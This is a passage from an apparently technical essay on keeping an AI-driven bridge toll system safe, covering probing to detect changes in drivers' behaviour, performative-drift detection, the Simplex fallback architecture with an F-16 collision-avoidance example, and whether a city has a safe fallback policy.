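$$y_t = \beta u_t + \varepsilon_t,$$

where $\beta$ is the number of cars an hour that each extra dollar keeps away and $\varepsilon_t$ is noise. If the toll never varies, $u_t$ is always zero and $\beta$ drops out of the equation. A change in drivers' response might still shift the usual level of traffic, but the city could not distinguish this from a change in how many people want to cross.

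Now suppose the city charges $a$ dollars more than usual on half of the mornings and $a$ dollars less on the rest. If the response changes by $\Delta\beta$, expected traffic moves by $a\Delta\beta$ every morning, in one direction or the other. With normally distributed noise of standard deviation $\sigma$, the information rate is

$$I = \frac{a^2\,\Delta\beta^2}{2\sigma^2}.$$

The city can pair each high-toll morning with a low-toll one and use only the difference in traffic. The usual level of traffic cancels out, so the city does not need to know it. The difference shifts by $2a\Delta\beta$ and has variance $2\sigma^2$, so each pair provides as much information as two separate mornings.

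Suppose the usual toll is 3 dollars, 4,600 cars an hour would cross if there were no toll, and the noise has a standard deviation of 80 cars an hour. The response falls from 220 cars an hour per dollar to 180, and the city allows one false alarm in 1,000 mornings. The table assumes one peak hour on each of 250 mornings a year.

| Variation in the toll | Information per morning | Mornings to detect, by the formula | Mornings to detect, more exactly | Revenue lost per year before the change |
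|---|---|---|---|---|
| ±$0.50 | 0.031 | 221 | 83 | $14,000 |
| ±$1 | 0.125 | 55 | 31 | $55,000 |
| ±$2 | 0.5 | 14 | 10 | $220,000 |

The city loses revenue because fewer drivers pay the higher toll and more pay the lower one. The average loss is $\beta a^2$ dollars an hour, or 220 dollars out of about 11,800 for a variation of 1 dollar. Since this loss and the information rate both grow with $a^2$, the formula gives a loss of about 10,000 dollars between the change and the alarm, whatever the size of the probe. Large probes cost more overall because the city also loses more revenue in the years before anything changes.

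If a day's operation on the outdated model costs $h$ dollars and drivers leave the assumed range once every $M$ mornings, the average daily cost that depends on $a$ is

$$\beta a^2 + \frac{h}{M}\cdot\frac{2\sigma^2\ln\gamma}{a^2\,\Delta\beta^2}.$$

If $h$ is 20,000 dollars and $M$ is 2,000, this is smallest when the toll varies by about 1.26 dollars. Doubling the harm raises the best variation only to about 1.50 dollars.

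Probing also affects the queue. At a toll of 2 dollars, 4,160 cars arrive an hour and the queue grows by 40 cars every 15 minutes. At 1 dollar, it grows by 95 cars every 15 minutes. After 45 minutes at 1 dollar, the queue reaches 285 cars and the system has to charge the maximum toll, which ends the probe.

### Changes that ordinary operation hides

Varying the toll slightly around its usual level measures the response only near that level. In the earlier example, the employers' refunds apply only above 4 dollars, so alternating the toll between 2 and 4 dollars would not reveal them.

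Nguyen and Huynh (2026), in *Diagnose, Recover, Certify*, study this problem in robots. A motor may weaken during a task that hardly uses it, but a later task will depend on it. They call a change *dormant* if the robot's data have exactly the same probability distribution with or without it. The information rate is then zero, so a passive detector cannot find the change however long it runs.

Their method chooses from a fixed library of short test movements. It compares the robot's response to each movement with what its model predicts for a healthy motor and for a weak one, and updates the probability that each motor has failed. It then uses a few more movements to measure how weak the motor is. For each possible future task, the method calculates a lower bound on how well the robot will perform, and switches to a fallback if the bound is too low.

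In tests on six simulated robots, the method's detection rate ranged from 16.5% of changes on a humanoid to 99.5% on a swimming robot. On a four-legged robot it detected 55.5%, compared with 8.5% for randomly chosen movements. Its performance bounds require a well-calibrated model and at most one changed part, which must be on a known list. In a test with faults of a severity missing from the calibration data, 27% of the bounds failed, even though the method chose the fallback 64% of the time.

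The city knows that the 6-dollar toll is the most important untested action, even though it has no complete list of the ways drivers might change. The betting test described earlier would take 14 months to detect that drivers no longer respond to this toll as the model predicts, because the system rarely charges it. Charging it for one planned quarter-hour every weekday would reduce this to about 12 weeks.

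### Probing only part of the time

The city may not need to run its most expensive experiment every day. *Quickest Change Detection with Cost-Constrained Experiment Design* (Lubenia and Banerjee, 2025) adapts CUSUM to choose between a better experiment and a cheaper one. The detector uses the better experiment while its running total is at or above zero. When the total falls below zero, the detector switches to the cheaper experiment until the total recovers or it has made a set number of cheap observations.

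Before a change, the designer can limit the better experiment to any fraction of the time, such as a tenth. After a change, the total tends to rise, so the detector uses the better experiment almost all the time. The limit therefore adds only a constant to the delay in detecting the change, however rare the city wants false alarms to be.

This result assumes that every experiment can reveal the change. A constant toll wouldn't reveal it, so the cheaper experiment could be a 25-cent variation in the toll. The city could also stop experimenting for a while, which the 2026 extension by Lubenia and Banerjee allows. During a pause, the detector raises its total by a fixed amount at each step, so experiments eventually resume even without new data.

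Businesses that set prices face a similar problem. *High-Dimensional Dynamic Pricing under Non-Stationarity* (2023) identifies three change points in consumer data from an online car-loan lender. Keskin and Zeevi (2015) propose a policy for sudden changes in demand that sets prices and repeatedly tests whether demand has changed. For gradual changes, they give older data less weight. *On Non-Stationary Dynamic Pricing* (2026) considers sellers who do not know which kind of change to expect. These methods aim to limit lost revenue, so they can stop relying on old data, whereas a safety monitor needs a fixed reference.

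### The checkerboard detector

Probing can also help show whether the system itself caused a change. Gower-Winter and colleagues designed their checkerboard detector for this. It replaces some of a model's predictions with a fixed pattern and checks whether people's behaviour follows the pattern.

Suppose the city uses software to approve applications for toll exemptions, and suspects that approvals encourage more applications from similar vehicles. The detector would work in three stages:

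1. **Forced predictions.** The detector divides applications into bands by one feature, such as the vehicle's age. It approves alternate bands and rejects the others, whatever the software would have decided. After a set number of applications, called a trial, it swaps the two groups.
2. **Density comparison.** For each trial, the detector compares the first applications with the last ones to see which kinds have become more common. It does this separately for correct and incorrect predictions.
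3. **Statistical test.** After all the trials, a Mann-Whitney U test, which compares two groups by ranking their values, checks whether the changes differ between correct and incorrect predictions.

If approvals attract similar applications, the approved bands should receive more applications during each trial, and the growth should move to the other bands after the swap. Cheaper fuel might also increase applications, but that increase is unlikely to follow the same pattern.

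Gower-Winter and colleagues tested the detector on artificial data in which each prediction of a certain kind made similar cases slightly more or less common. They ran each setting 50 times, with 100,000 cases per run. A trial normally lasted 1,000 cases. The detector compared the first 100 with the last 100 at a significance level of 1%. The table shows how often it reported performative drift in two supplementary experiments.

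| Strength of the drift | Predictions make similar cases rarer | Only one of two classes responds to predictions |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10% | 10% |
| 0.0001 | 4% | 10% |
| 0.001 | 50% | 72% |
| 0.01 | 100% | 94% |
| 0.1 | 94% | 96% |

The detector found strong drift reliably, but it reported the weakest drift no more often than it raised false alarms. Across all experiments, the false detection rate ranged from 0% to 20%. It was often far above the 1% expected from the significance level, though the paper describes it as low.

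Longer trials improved detection because the drift had more time to develop. Giving the test a smaller share of the cases weakened it. A deployed model that made random predictions could handle up to 75% of the cases before detection fell noticeably, but when the model itself caused drift, detection was already falling at 25%. That model soon pushed the data into a stable state, so there was no drift left to find. A city would therefore do better to run the test early, before drivers have settled into new habits.

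The detector worked well under most intrinsic drift, but it lost power when sudden changes came more often than once per trial. A group of cases that drifts from one band into another during a trial can also cause it to give wrong results. ADWIN, an ordinary drift detector, detected performative drift more reliably when paired with a model that caused the drift, but it could not identify the cause.

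Gower-Winter and colleagues had no real data with known performative drift, so they added artificial drift to three existing data sets. Detection was almost perfect on data about drinking water and loans, except when the drift was very weak. The detector found no drift in the data on credit card fraud, where only 0.17% of cases were fraudulent.

The timescale may be the main obstacle to using the detector on people. Each run contained 100 trials, which would take more than eight years if drivers need a month to react to each new pattern of approvals, although strong drift might show up much sooner. The detector also runs its test only once, at the end, and the paper leaves a continuous version to future work.

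### Keeping probes safe

A probe could cause the harm it is meant to prevent. *A Formal gatekeeper Framework for Safe Dual Control with Active Exploration* (Naveed, Agrawal and Panagou, 2025) describes a robot that prepares an informative manoeuvre and a safe backup at each planning step. The robot considers the manoeuvre only if it can prove that it will stay safe throughout and can rejoin the backup afterwards, and if the predicted extra cost is within a set limit. Otherwise it follows the backup. On two simulated drones with unknown air resistance, the total cost was 82.5% and 81.3% of the cost of a cautious plan that learned nothing.

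The 2026 paper by Naveed and colleagues offers two kinds of safety guarantee. For a simulated drone, safety holds for every level of air resistance and every disturbance within stated limits. For a simulated racing car with unknown tyre grip, the method runs each plan 1,000 times under random conditions and accepts it only if the estimated chance of failure is below a set tolerance. The second guarantee covers one planning step at a time, not a whole lap. In a separate test on a slippery track, the plans accepted at tolerances of 5% and 10% both exceeded the tyres' limits.

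Probing selectively was also more efficient. The car spent 10.5 seconds of a 76.4-second lap on informative manoeuvres. Controllers with a weighted reward for information spent more than 70 seconds on them and finished more slowly.

These methods assume that the unknown quantity stays constant, so they learn about a system without detecting changes in it. The safety check also depends on a model, which is a problem when the probe is meant to test whether that model is still valid. For example, a 1-dollar toll is safe only if the city can clear the resulting queue by charging 6 dollars, but how drivers respond to a 6-dollar toll may be what has changed.

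The city can avoid this by testing a higher toll when traffic is light. If only 3,500 cars an hour would cross the bridge without a toll, a 6-dollar toll can't push the queue past its limit, because the bridge can carry 4,000 cars an hour and so could handle the traffic even if the toll deterred nobody. The city would still have to watch the side roads, and people who drive on quiet mornings may respond differently from those who drive at the peak.

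### Whether a test measures the right response

People may treat a brief test differently from a lasting policy. In the earlier example about expectations, each dollar of toll kept away 250 cars if drivers expected it but only 50 if they didn't, so a surprise increase of 1 dollar would wrongly suggest that the response had collapsed. The city could avoid this by announcing each toll in advance and keeping it for several weeks, although the effects of season and fuel prices would then cancel out less well.

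The right length for a test depends on which response the proof relies on. The queue proof relies on how drivers respond when a lorry breaks down and the system charges 6 dollars without warning, perhaps for an hour, so a brief, unannounced test measures that response well. To learn whether families will move house because of the toll, the city would need a test lasting years.

Spillovers between groups can also distort the result. Suppose a city has two bridges and raises the toll on one of them by a dollar. This drives away 200 cars an hour, 120 of which switch to the other bridge. The difference in traffic between the bridges therefore changes by 320 cars an hour, although raising both tolls would keep only 80 away from each. The city could avoid this error by raising both tolls together on randomly chosen days. Some drivers would then postpone trips from expensive days to cheap ones,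 which also exaggerates the response, so the analysis might have to leave out the days next to each change.

Probing can change the behaviour it measures. Drivers who face unpredictable tolls may start to check the price every morning and become more responsive, or they may apply for an exemption and stop responding at all. *Generalized Information Gathering Under Dynamics Uncertainty* (Palafox, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives a general measure of how much a planned action will reveal, including about other agents. But it assumes that the unknown quantities evolve independently of the actions, so it does not account for probes that change how drivers respond. Small probes in a random order should disturb drivers less than large or predictable ones. The city should also treat the probes as part of its toll rule, so that the verified social model describes how people respond to the rule and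 its probes together.

### Consent and public authority

The checkerboard detector requires deliberately wrong decisions, and Gower-Winter and colleagues acknowledge that this may be "infeasible or unethical". The objection is much stronger for some systems than others. If a coin toss each morning decides whether a toll is a dollar higher or lower, a daily commuter's yearly bill typically changes by about 16 dollars. But a family that loses a benefit because its application fell in the wrong band could miss a rent payment.

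It is hard to get every driver's consent to a test that changes a toll. Drivers who refuse to take part would still sit in the queues that the test causes, and a test on volunteers may not show how everyone else responds. Permission would therefore have to come from a public body that can be held accountable for the decision, such as an elected council. The council could set the range of tolls and the length of the test in advance, limit the cost to any one person, exempt people who can't choose when they travel, and require the city to publish the results.

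Supporters of probing can reply that the city also exposes people to risk without their consent if it relies on an untested model. This is a good argument for small, reversible tests of an assumption that safety depends on, but it is much weaker if nobody has committed to act on the result.

### Holdouts and staggered rollout

A *holdout* is a group that the system does not act on. For example, the city could charge 1,000 randomly chosen drivers a flat 3 dollars, however long the queue is. If these drivers and everyone else start to cross more often, the cause is probably something outside the system, such as cheaper fuel. If only the drivers who pay the variable toll change their habits, the system is the more likely cause.

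The comparison is imperfect because the holdout drivers also benefit from shorter queues and may change their habits as a result. Changes also take longer to detect in a small group. If each driver crosses on four mornings in ten, chance alone moves the daily share who cross by about 1.5 percentage points. By the delay formula, a lasting shift of one point would take about 33 mornings to detect, even if the mornings were independent. A holdout that never pays 6 dollars also provides no evidence about how drivers respond to that price.

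In a *staggered rollout*, the city introduces the system in stages and compares the roads that have it with those that don't yet. With 40 roads, it could add four a month in random order. This is easier to justify than a permanent holdout because every road eventually gets the same treatment. But the comparison shows only how drivers respond in the first months, and after the tenth month no roads are left to compare with. The city could create new comparisons by introducing each later change to the toll rule the same way.

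## The Simplex pattern: switching to a simpler, verified controller

Monitoring and probing can show the city that its model of drivers is wrong, but the city still has to manage the bridge the next morning. Control engineers handle similar problems with the Simplex architecture, which keeps a simpler controller ready and switches to it while that controller can still keep the system safe.

Sha, Rajkumar and Gagliardi (1995), in *A Software Architecture for Dependable and Evolvable Industrial Computing Systems*, describe Simplex, which lets a new control program run while a trusted one stands by to take over. They wanted to help factories and defence systems whose operators were afraid to upgrade their software. In one of their examples, a plant never adopted an improved process because the last change to its control code had stopped production. Taking a majority vote among several computers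 doesn't solve this, because a new program installed on a minority of them is outvoted, and a bug in one installed on a majority can bring the system down. Sha and colleagues invited audiences to plant bugs in Simplex software that was balancing an upright pendulum, and the bugs could not make it perform worse than the trusted program. Seto, Krogh and colleagues (1998), in *The simplex architecture for safe on-line control system upgrades*, applied the design to a process used in making computer chips.

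### The three components

The *advanced controller* normally runs the system and performs well, but it needs no verification. The *baseline controller* is a simpler, verified fallback. The *decision module*, which must also be verified, chooses which controller runs the system.

The toll system already has this structure. The AI software that picks the everyday tolls is the advanced controller, the 6-dollar toll is the baseline, and the rule that imposes it at 250 cars is the decision module. The queue proof therefore does not depend on how the software picks its tolls. Hobbs, Mote and colleagues (2022) point out in *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* that verification gets no harder as the advanced controller becomes more complex, and that nobody has to repeat it when that controller is updated. The city could install a far more capable AI model and the proof would still hold,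 as long as drivers behaved as the proof assumes.

### Admissible and recoverable states

A state is *admissible* if it satisfies every safety constraint, as Mehmood, Stoller and colleagues (2020), in *A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems*, define it. The recoverable set is smaller, because it contains only the states from which the baseline controller can keep the system safe from then on. Phan, Grosu and colleagues (2019), in *Neural Simplex Architecture*, give an exact definition. Let $f(s,a)$ be the state that follows if a controller takes action $a$ in state $s$, let $\beta(s)$ be the baseline's action, and let $\mathcal{U}$ be the set of unsafe states. The recoverable set $\mathcal{R}$ is the largest set for which

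$$s \in \mathcal{R} \;\Rightarrow\; f(s, \beta(s)) \in \mathcal{R} \qquad\text{and}\qquad \mathcal{R} \cap \mathcal{U} = \emptyset.$$

From any state in $\mathcal{R}$, the baseline's action leads to another state in $\mathcal{R}$, and none of these states is unsafe.

Phan and colleagues use the example of a small rover whose baseline controller brakes as hard as it can. From speed $v$, with maximum deceleration $a_{\max}$, the rover stops after a distance of $v^2/(2a_{\max})$. At 10 metres per second and a deceleration of 5 metres per second squared, that distance is 10 metres. If the rover is heading towards a wall 8 metres away at that speed, its state is admissible because it has not hit anything, but it is not recoverable because the rover cannot stop in time. Better brakes would enlarge the set of recoverable states without changing the set of admissible ones.

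On the bridge, any queue of up to 500 cars is admissible. If the model is right, any such queue is also recoverable, because the 6-dollar toll shrinks it. But if each dollar keeps away only 100 cars, peak traffic at that toll produces a queue of more than 500 cars within an hour and a quarter, even if the road starts empty. The recoverable set therefore depends on the model of drivers as well as on the baseline controller.

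### The switching margin

A decision module checks the state only at intervals, and the advanced controller may do the worst possible thing in between. Let $r$ be the fastest rate at which the state can approach the edge of the recoverable set, and $\Delta$ the time between checks. By the next check, the state may have moved a distance of

$$\text{margin} = r\,\Delta.$$

The module must therefore switch as soon as the state is within this distance of the edge.

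For the toll system, $r$ is 1,000 cars an hour and $\Delta$ is a quarter of an hour. The margin is therefore 250 cars, so the rule imposes the maximum toll when the queue reaches 250 cars rather than 500. If the city could check and reset the toll every five minutes, the margin would be 83 cars, and the software could choose tolls freely until the queue reached 417.

Old data and slow switching widen the margin in the same way. If the queue count is always five minutes old, the queue may have grown by another 83 cars since it was taken. With resets every 15 minutes, the system would then have to switch at 167 cars.

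### Automatic ground-collision avoidance

In May 2016 a student pilot passed out over Arizona while turning an F-16 at nearly nine times the force of gravity. The aircraft dived from above 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds, while the instructor, in another aircraft, shouted over the radio for the student to recover. The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) then levelled the wings and pulled the aircraft out of the dive less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

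As Hobbs and colleagues explain, the pilot is the advanced controller in this system. The baseline is one fixed manoeuvre, a roll to wings level followed by a pull-up at five times the force of gravity. The software keeps predicting the path the aircraft would follow if the manoeuvre started now, and starts it if that path meets the mapped terrain plus a safety buffer. Once the aircraft is clear, the pilot regains control.

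The designers also had to avoid switching too early. In a 1995 study, pilots flew towards the ground at various angles and speeds and pulled up when they felt they had to. The designers concluded that an alert pilot would already have acted by the time only 1.5 seconds remained, so an automatic recovery after that point would not be a nuisance. One pilot said a single false recovery would probably make pilots turn the system off. The requirements therefore put "do no harm" and "do not interfere" ahead of preventing collisions. Pilots can interrupt a recovery or turn the system off, and it does not activate during landing or if a subsystem it relies on has failed.

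The U.S. Air Force reports that tests of the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) ended in 2010 after 103 flights and 1,670 automatic recoveries without a failure. The system entered service in 2014. Crashes in which a pilot flies a working aircraft into the ground cause 75% of F-16 pilot deaths, according to *Auto GCAS-ACAS-ICAS* (Weber, 2024). The Air Force Research Laboratory, which helped develop the system, says it can prevent 98% of such crashes and credits it with saving 12 pilots and 11 aircraft (*Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance*, undated). Work to expand and upgrade the system was still under way in May 2026 (U.S. Air Force, *Airmen work on the life-saving automatic ground collision avoidance system*, 2026).

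This is a strong record, but the conditions are unusually favourable. Engineers know how an F-16 responds to its controls, and the system gets the aircraft's position from GPS and the shape of the ground from a digital terrain database. The ground also doesn't change in response to the aircraft, whereas drivers respond to tolls.

### What the main variants relax

In the original design, the baseline keeps control permanently after a switch. In Neural Simplex, the advanced controller is a neural network and can regain control. While the baseline runs the system, the network keeps producing actions, which are not carried out, and a training algorithm penalises it for any that would take the system out of the recoverable set. Control returns when a simulation shows that the retrained network would not soon trigger another switch, or when the state is far enough from the switching boundary. Phan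 and colleagues tested the penalties on a simulated pendulum with 1,000 starting states. Networks trained on the baseline's substitute actions produced an unrecoverable action in every run, while those trained with penalties never did.

The condition for switching back has to be stricter than the one for switching away, or the two controllers would keep alternating. Mehmood and colleagues require the state to be several margins from the edge. If the city checked every five minutes and required three margins, it would take control from the software when the queue reached 417 cars and return it when the queue fell to 250. But if the city switched because drivers' behavior had left the range covered by the proof, it would need a new proof before switching back, even if the queue were short.

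Mehmood and colleagues designed their version of Simplex for groups of agents that each have their own decision module. They split a limit shared by two neighbours equally between them, so neither has to know what the other will do. For example, two toll roads that divert cars onto the same side street could each use up to half of its spare capacity.

*The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) presents a version of Simplex that does not require a verified baseline. The decision module stores a plan that it has already checked and that stays safe indefinitely, such as steering a car to the roadside and stopping. At each step, the unverified baseline proposes a new plan that begins with the advanced controller's next action. If the module can show in time that the new plan is safe, it replaces the stored plan and lets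 the action go ahead. Otherwise, the system continues with the stored plan. In a simulation of 15 F-16s crossing a circle, neural networks caused a collision when they controlled the aircraft directly, but with the checks the aircraft stayed at least 1,500 feet apart.

For the toll system, a stored plan might be one ordinary toll, then a 6-dollar toll until the queue clears. The method still needs an accurate model to check the plan. Mehmood and colleagues do not consider this too great a burden, because traditional methods need one too. Their view is reasonable for models of aircraft but less so for models of drivers.

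Another limitation is that a single recoverable set has to allow for the worst conditions, so the system often switches earlier than necessary. Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues (2026), in *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification*, divide the possible conditions into ranges and work out in advance where a fallback controller can recover in each. While the system runs, the decision module uses these results to construct the safe region for current conditions and can switch between several fallbacks. In tests that included a physical robot, the module's calculations took 0.028 milliseconds on average and 4.13 at most, less than a tenth of the time between control actions.

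The toll system could use the same idea on quiet holidays. If at most 4,200 cars an hour would arrive without a toll, the queue could grow by only 50 cars between resets, and the software could choose tolls freely while the queue was no longer than 450 cars. But this works only for conditions that someone has analysed in advance.

*Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* proposes Simplex as the runtime layer for systems with learned components. Each component would have specified operating conditions and would send an alert when they no longer held, instead of passing on doubtful results. The proposal is a research agenda, and the design has not been tested. A traffic camera could send an alert when fog blocked its view, but it could not detect that drivers had become less sensitive to price, so the city would still need a separate test for that.

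### Switching because the model is false

These designs usually switch controllers when the state is close to the edge of the recoverable set, for example when a queue is long or an aircraft is low. This protects against a bad advanced controller, but not against a false model. In the earlier example of employers' refunds, the system correctly imposed the 6-dollar toll at 250 cars, but the queue kept growing.

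*RSimplex* (Wang, Hovakimyan and Sha, 2018) adds a second trigger for physical damage, which can change how a machine responds to its controls. A monitor estimates how far the machine's movement differs from the model's prediction for the commands it received. If the difference is larger than an undamaged machine could produce, control switches to the fallback, even if the state is far from the edge of the safe region. In simulations of 5,000 failures in an aircraft's pitch control, the monitor detected 99.9% of them within 0.2 seconds.

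Switching helps only if the fallback works on the damaged machine and the state is still recoverable. The RSimplex fallback is designed to handle any damage within known bounds, and its recoverable set is smaller to allow for the errors such damage could cause. The city would similarly need a fallback that does not depend on the failed assumption, so the 6-dollar toll is not a safe fallback if drivers no longer respond to tolls as the model assumes.

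### Whether the reserve outlasts the delay

When the trigger is evidence that the model is false, the margin also has to cover the detection delay $D$, the reporting lag $L$ and the switching time $S$:

$$\text{margin} = r\,(\Delta + D + L + S).$$

Suppose the city's second fallback bans a fifth of all cars each weekday, according to the last digit of the number plate. If drivers obey, the ban works as long as no more than 5,000 cars an hour want to cross, because it then lets at most 4,000 cross. Peak demand is now 4,600 cars an hour, and planners believe it can grow by at most 10 cars an hour each week. The reserve of 400 cars an hour therefore lasts at least 40 weeks.

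Suppose that drivers' response falls from 200 cars per dollar to 160, half a standard deviation of the city's weekly estimates, just as the peak starts growing at its fastest rate. If the city allows one false alarm in 1,000 weeks, the delay formula gives 55 weeks to detect the change. That is too slow, because by then the peak is 5,150 cars an hour, and 4,120 arrive even with the ban. A toll on top of the ban might help, but the city could no longer prove how much.

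At the lower response, the 6-dollar toll can still shrink the queue until week 36, so the city would get little warning from watching the queue. If the city needs four weeks to introduce the ban, waiting for the queue to grow uses up the rest of the reserve.

A week between checks and half a week of reporting lag bring the total delay to 60.5 weeks, which requires a margin of 605 cars an hour. The ban would be a dependable fallback only if peak traffic was below about 4,400 cars an hour when drivers changed their behavior.

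CUSUM's exact worst-case average is shorter, about 31 weeks, and the city has 34.5 weeks for detection after allowing for the other delays. But this average doesn't guarantee that the fallback will be ready in time. In the worst case, a continuous-time approximation gives about a one in three chance that the alarm comes too late. For a 99% chance of switching in time, the reserve would have to last about 98 weeks. If the city instead allowed a false alarm about every 100 weeks, the chance of a late alarm would fall to about 5%, but each false alarm would ban a fifth of cars unnecessarily.

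## Whether society has a safe state to fall back to

The number-plate ban is a usable fallback only if it still suits the city when the alarm sounds. Engineers can often avoid this worry because their machines have a safe state to wait in. Hobbs and colleagues give the examples of a car stopping in a safe place, an aeroplane flying in circles and a spacecraft staying in a safe orbit. A city has no such state, because people still have to get to work while the toll system is off.

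Applied to a city, the Simplex argument needs four premises:

1. The city can say which states are acceptable, and measure them in time to act.
2. Some known policy keeps the city within those states, starting from wherever it is when the alarm sounds.
3. The evidence for that policy does not depend on the model that has just failed.
4. The switch does not itself provoke a harmful response.

### Stating and measuring what is acceptable

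A limit of 500 cars is easy to state, but a fallback could meet it and still strand nurses on the wrong side of the river. Hobbs and colleagues write that even for machines, designers can rarely put every constraint into a single formula, so they add special rules. For example, the F-16's collision-avoidance system must not take over while the aircraft is refuelling in the air. In a city, people also disagree about what is acceptable.

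The city can reply that a fallback only has to prevent a short list of severe harms, such as blocked ambulances, and that people who disagree about tolls may agree on that list. This seems right, though the guarantee then covers only those harms.

How often the city has to measure depends on how fast deviations can grow. Guo's survey *Exploring the Capability and Limits of the Feedback Mechanism* considers a single quantity whose behaviour is unknown, except that a deviation can grow at a rate of at most $L$. If a controller measures the quantity every $h$ units of time, some control rule keeps it bounded whenever $Lh < \ln 4 \approx 1.39$. If $Lh > 7.53$, every rule fails for some behaviour that fits the assumption. The survey leaves the range between these two values open.

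If a deviation can grow by 10% a day, weekly figures are frequent enough ($Lh = 0.7$), but quarterly figures are not ($Lh = 9.1$), whatever the policy. If families' moves across the river add only 1% a month to a deviation, even yearly figures are frequent enough. So the city can probably satisfy this premise for queues, which it counts within minutes, and for very slow changes. The hard cases are harms that grow within weeks but reach official statistics months later.

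### Why the old policy may no longer work

Before the city bought its AI system, staff set the bridge toll by hand and charged 4 dollars throughout the morning peak. Without a toll, 4,600 cars an hour would have come, and each dollar of toll kept 250 away, so 3,600 arrived. Five years later, families have moved across the river because the bridge is quick, and two bus routes have closed because their passengers now drive. Without a toll, 5,300 cars an hour would now come, and each dollar keeps only 160 away. If the city went back to the 4-dollar toll, 4,660 cars an hour would arrive and the queue would pass its limit in 45 minutes. The staff who would have noticed and raised the toll have left.

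This is *path dependence*, meaning that the effect of a policy depends on what came before it. A real example is Stockholm, which charged drivers to enter or leave its centre in a trial from January to July 2006, then stopped. *The Stockholm congestion charges* (Börjesson, Eliasson and colleagues, 2012) compares traffic with that in the same months of 2005.

| Period | Charge | Traffic compared with 2005 |
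|---|---|---|
| January 2006 | Yes | −28% |
| March to June 2006 | Yes | −20% to −22% |
| August 2006 to July 2007 | No | −5% to −10% |
| August 2007 | Yes | −21% |

Most of the traffic came back as soon as the charge ended, but some drivers stayed away for the whole year. Their number is uncertain because of roadworks and faulty counting equipment. Fuel prices had changed too little to explain why they stayed away. Börjesson and colleagues suggest that some drivers had found alternatives they preferred, and that others had paid for an alternative, such as a motorcycle, and kept using it.

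*The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026) reports a less reversible effect, from a randomised experiment on the social network X. The researchers paid US users to spend about seven weeks with either the algorithmic feed or a chronological one, and 4,965 people completed the study. Among those who had been using the chronological feed, switching the algorithm on moved opinions on policy and current events by 0.12 standard deviations in a conservative direction. Switching it off had no comparable effect on those who had been using the algorithmic feed. The algorithm had led people to follow new accounts, and they kept following them after it was switched off, so their chronological feed differed from the one they would have had without the algorithm. The effects were small, and partisanship did not change. Users had chosen their original feeds, so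 part of the asymmetry may come from differences between the two groups.

Neither case rules out a fallback, because the city only needs a policy that works from its current state, even if its old traffic never returns. A flat toll of 8.25 dollars, for example, would hold arrivals to 3,980 cars an hour. In control theory, the *viability kernel* is the set of states from which at least one workable policy exists. Dependence also takes time to build. OpenAI could easily restore the earlier GPT-4o partly because users had had the new version for only a few days. In Stockholm, seven months of charges had a modest lasting effect, and the charge worked as well as before when it returned. Five or ten years of reliance could have a much larger lasting effect.

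### How weak the fallback's assumptions can be

The 8.25-dollar toll works only if each dollar keeps away 160 cars, and the city has just learned not to trust such figures. *The Swedish Congestion Charges* reports that drivers in both Stockholm and Gothenburg responded much less to a later increase in the charge than to its introduction. Over the years, drivers became more sensitive to the price in Stockholm and less sensitive in Gothenburg. A city that used first-year data to prove its fallback toll safe could easily have overestimated the toll's effect.

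The strongest reply is that a fallback does not have to be efficient, so it can rest on much weaker assumptions than the main system.

| Fallback | What its proof assumes | Who can still cross |
|---|---|---|
| 6-dollar toll | At most 5,000 cars an hour want to cross; each dollar keeps away at least 200 | Anyone who pays |
| Ban on a fifth of cars | At most 5,000 want to cross; every banned driver obeys | Four drivers in five |
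| Ban on half of cars | At most 5,300 want to cross; half of the banned drivers obey | Half of drivers, legally |
| Barrier before the junction | Drivers stop at the barrier | Nobody |

The fallback in each row depends less on drivers' willingness to cooperate, or not at all on how they respond to price, but it also lets fewer of them use the bridge. The ban on half of cars looks like the best compromise for an emergency, because only 3,975 cars an hour arrive even if half of the banned drivers ignore it. The barrier keeps the junction clear under almost any behaviour, but 5,300 drivers an hour then have to find another way to work. They may block other junctions, and if the hospital's staff can't get to work, it is of little use to have proved that ambulances can reach the bridge.

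Could a cleverer fallback avoid this trade-off by learning how people behave as it goes? Control theorists have worked out how far that can go. They study systems of the form

$$x_{t+1} = f(x_t) + u_t + w_{t+1},$$

where $x$ is the state, $u$ the controller's adjustment, $w$ a bounded disturbance and $f$ an unknown response. The only assumption about $f$ is a limit $L$ on its slope: if two states are a certain distance apart, the responses to them are at most $L$ times as far apart, plus a fixed allowance. Roughly, $L$ is how much an error can grow between one decision and the next.

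For a single quantity, Liang-Liang Xie and Lei Guo proved in 2000 that one rule can keep $x$ bounded for every such $f$ as long as

$$L < \tfrac{3}{2} + \sqrt{2} \approx 2.91.$$

Their rule looks up the most similar past state and assumes the system will respond as it did then. If an error can grow by a factor of 2.91 or more between decisions, every possible rule fails for some $f$. That limit is surprisingly high, since it means an error can nearly triple between decisions.

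It shrinks quickly when many quantities influence each other. Liu (2026), in *A Game-Theoretic Characterization of Feedback Capability for Fully Coupled Vector-Valued Nonparametric Systems*, proves that there is an exact limit for any number of quantities, $d$, and that for large $d$ it is approximately

$$1 + \frac{\ln d}{2d}.$$

The limit is below 1.141 for 100 quantities and below 1.02 for 1,000. So if the city knows only that errors in 1,000 linked quantities can grow by up to 2% between decisions, no rule is certain to contain them. In *Feedback Capacity over Networks*, Li and Shi (2017) find a similar effect in networks, where the limit of 2.91 is divided by a measure of how strongly the parts are connected.

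These theorems make the controller's task easier than a city's in two ways. The controller can adjust every quantity directly and by any amount, which no city can do. "Bounded" also means only that the state does not grow forever, so a queue of 50,000 cars would count as a success. But the theorems make the task harder by requiring the rule to work for the worst possible $f$, when real drivers are not trying to defeat it. They also leave out things a city knows, such as that a higher toll hardly ever attracts more cars. The results show that a fallback needs some knowledge of how people behave, not that cities are uncontrollable, so the designers have to find knowledge that would still hold if the main model failed.

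### Harm from the switch itself

Stopping a service harms people who have arranged their lives around it. A nurse who bought a house across the river because the bridge was quick may not reach a shift on time under the ban. Engineers use the word *innocuity* for the requirement that a safety mechanism has no unacceptable effect on the system around it.

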